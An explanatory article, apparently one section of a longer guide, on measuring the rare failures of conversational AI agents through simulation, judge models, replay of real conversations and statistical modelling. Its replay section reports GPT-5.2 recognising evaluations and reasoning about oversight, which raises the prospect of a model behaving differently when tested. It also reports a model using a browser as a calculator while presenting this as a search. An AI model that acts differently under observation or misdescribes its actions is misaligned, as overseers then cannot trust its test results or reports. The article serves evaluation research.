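*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) shows why severe failures should be reported separately. In its 256 test scenarios, simulated patients hide dangerous facts and pressure the agent. Training raised the agent's overall safety score from 0.36 to 0.67. But the trained agent still failed to escalate urgent cases in 12.9% of the scenarios, down from 30.5% before training, and missed warning signs in 6.2%. A clinic deciding whether to use the agent would need the trained agent's two failure rates more than the overall score. These rates don't predict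 how often the agent would fail with ordinary patients, because the researchers chose the scenarios to be difficult.

Tests with real patients have the opposite weakness, which is that they can miss rare conditions. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 patients talked to AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, while a doctor watched. The doctor never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, so the true rate of such stops is probably below 3%. But a condition that affects one patient in 100 would be absent from more than a third of samples of 100.

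### Who grades the conversations?

A program can check whether a refund reached the right account, but a clinician or another model has to judge whether an agent explored a symptom properly. Lim and colleagues tested their judge on 240 written dialogues, 160 of which contained a hazard. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, detected 99.9% of the hazardous dialogues, and human clinicians detected 95%. Both wrongly flagged about 16% of the safe ones.

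False alarms do little harm in a set where two-thirds of the dialogues are hazardous. With an agent that makes a hazardous mistake in 1% of its conversations, the same judge would flag about 17% of them, and only one flag in 17 would be genuine. An evaluator can correct for this if the judge's own error rates are known:

true hazard rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

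But the 16% comes from only 80 safe dialogues, and its margin of error of about eight percentage points would be far larger than a hazard rate of 1%. The judge is therefore good for choosing which conversations a clinician should read, but it is poorly suited to measuring rare failures directly.

### Simulated customers

Scenario tests for conversational agents usually use a language model to play the customer, as τ-bench does. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on τ-bench's 165 tasks. Compared with people, the simulators gave more information at the start, objected less when things went wrong and behaved more like one another. An agent that handles confused or annoyed customers badly would therefore find these tests easier than dealing with real customers.

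Whether simulated customers overstate or understate an agent's error rate depends on the task and the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that they made agents look worse than they were on difficult retail tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulators were least accurate at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a simulated error rate for those customers would be especially doubtful.

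Some faults in simulated customers don't affect the agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a customer who volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it. The agent still passes, but the test no longer shows whether it would have asked. Checks on the simulators can also miss faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), none of four evaluation methods detected a simulator that favoured a particular agent, even though the bias changed the agents' ranking.

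The Brazilian bank Nubank has compared simulated conversations with real ones for an agent that helps customers with card deliveries. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89% of real customers wrote 50 words or fewer in the whole conversation, compared with 22% of simulated ones. Bank staff who read a mixture of transcripts correctly identified 84% of the real conversations and 70% of the simulated ones.

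The simulation still identified the best and worst of four versions of the agent, though it swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, which could easily be chance with only four versions, although Alcobaça and colleagues call it high. Their better evidence is that the simulation exposed a fault in a cheaper model, which failed to look up the status of a request properly in 35% of simulated conversations, compared with 2% for the existing model. Engineers improved the cheaper model's instructions before any customer used it. In a live trial, customers then resolved 8.8 percentage points more of their cases without asking for a person.

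Nubank uses simulation to choose which versions to try live, and doesn't treat the simulated failure rates as forecasts. Its simulated tools return invented answers, so the simulations can't reveal a fault in the bank's real systems.

### Sharing data between scenarios

Statistical models can estimate each scenario's error rate more accurately from a small number of runs by treating scenarios as related. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time across many scenarios, and an evaluator gives that average the same weight as 20 extra runs. A scenario with no failures in 20 runs then gets an estimated error rate of 5% instead of zero, and one with eight failures in 20 gets 25% instead of 40%. Both estimates move towards the average, which reduces the effect of luck.

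In practice, the data determine how strongly the estimates should move. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, recommends generalised linear mixed models for this. These give each question its own difficulty but assume that all the difficulties come from a common distribution. The more the questions differ, the more the model relies on each question's own results rather than on the average.

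NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, distinguishes an AI's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. A buyer normally wants the second figure, which has a wider margin of error because the benchmark contains only some of the possible questions. NIST tested the method on 22 models and three benchmarks. In many cases, the method gave narrower margins than the usual calculations, but it requires extra assumptions, which evaluators can partly check.

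The same models show whether results vary mainly between questions or between repeats of the same question. AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. In one set, about tables of penguins, a model's results were fairly consistent for each question but differed more between questions. In the other, about logical fallacies, repeats of the same question varied more. An evaluator with a limited budget should add new questions to the penguin set and more repeats to the fallacy set.

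*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to an agent that reads hazard warnings from a web page about a chemical. The paper tests three models on chemicals with one warning and chemicals with several. No model made a mistake on the chemicals with one warning, in about 20 runs each. On the chemicals with several, GPT-5 mini failed none of 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash 7 of 69, and a small Qwen model 30 of 70. Because the method shares information between the two groups of chemicals, it gave the three models different upper estimates of the error rate on chemicals with one warning: 8%, 12% and 14%.

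Sharing data between scenarios is reasonable if a model that misreads long lists is also more likely to misread a single warning. If the two tasks have little in common, it would be misleading. The greater danger is a scenario that is much worse than the rest, because a statistical model that pulls estimates towards the average will make it look safer than it is. A firm should therefore also check the estimate for each severe scenario against that scenario's own results.

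Sharing data can't make up for a lack of variety either. Tunctürk and colleagues used only nine chemicals and ran each about ten times. When they treated every run as independent, their estimates of GPT-5 mini's overall failure rate ranged from 0.05% to 3.6%, depending on their starting assumptions. When they counted each chemical once, the range was 0.4% to 34%.

### Replaying real conversations

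Models can often tell that a scenario is a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The model labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

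In tests designed to reveal misbehaviour, 62% to 76% of GPT-5.2's runs included reasoning about how its work was being overseen, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. An error rate from such tests may not apply when the model treats the customer as real, though a model that can detect a test won't necessarily behave differently in one.

OpenAI addresses this by replaying real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the resulting rates as forecasts for the new model. After its release, they ran the same grader on real conversations to check the forecasts. The replayed conversations looked about as natural to the model as real ones.

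The forecasts were good at separating common kinds of misbehaviour from rare ones. When a rate changed by at least half between releases, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that allowed a comparison with tests built from difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better on average than assuming no change. Many rates stayed close to their previous level, and a fixed bias in the replay method mainly affected the forecasts for those rates.

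Replay's largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, which engineers can reduce. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

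Agents are harder to replay because their tools change things. A firm can't send a customer's refund again to see what a new agent would do next, so another model has to simulate the tool's response. In a test on coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, a model comparing real and simulated sessions initially mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

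Outsiders usually can't see a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones in chatbots, but no comparable result exists yet for agents that use tools.

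### Scenarios nobody listed

Replay can include scenarios that nobody thought to list, but only if they have already happened. It also needs enough conversations, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are more likely to go wrong and correcting the estimate to account for this, but oversampling can't cover a situation that arises only because a new model has new abilities.

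A firm can still estimate how much of its work its list has missed. A formula by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good uses the kinds of request that have turned up exactly once:

share of requests of kinds not yet seen ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ requests examined

If the refund agent's owner examines 2,000 requests and finds 12 kinds that occur only once, about 0.6% of future requests will be of kinds nobody has seen. The agent might handle all of these correctly or none of them, so its overall error rate is between 1.9% and 2.5%. The rate of severe failures could rise proportionally much more, from 3.6 per 10,000 requests to about 64, if the agent paid the wrong person in every unseen case.

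Only monitoring after release will show what those requests are. Monitoring also has to detect changes that make earlier test results out of date, as Pan and colleagues warn. A shift in the mix of requests is easy to spot because nobody has to grade the agent's work. If requests about missing parcels rise from 2% to 10% of the total, a sample of 200 requests will contain about 20 of them instead of four.

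A change in the error rate within a scenario takes much longer to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate on missing parcels has risen from 20% to 30%, the owner would have to check about 140 such cases. Because missing parcels make up only 2% of requests, the agent would have to handle about 7,000 requests to produce that many cases.

That delay may be acceptable for refunds, but not for a hazard that could injure someone. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Joselowitz of Ufonia, the company behind MATRIX, argued that monitoring cannot be the first test of a scenario already known to be dangerous, because patients may be harmed before anyone sees the results. Simulation is the better place to test those scenarios. When monitoring reveals a new scenario, the developer can add it to the catalogue, estimate how common it is and test every later version of the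 agent on it.
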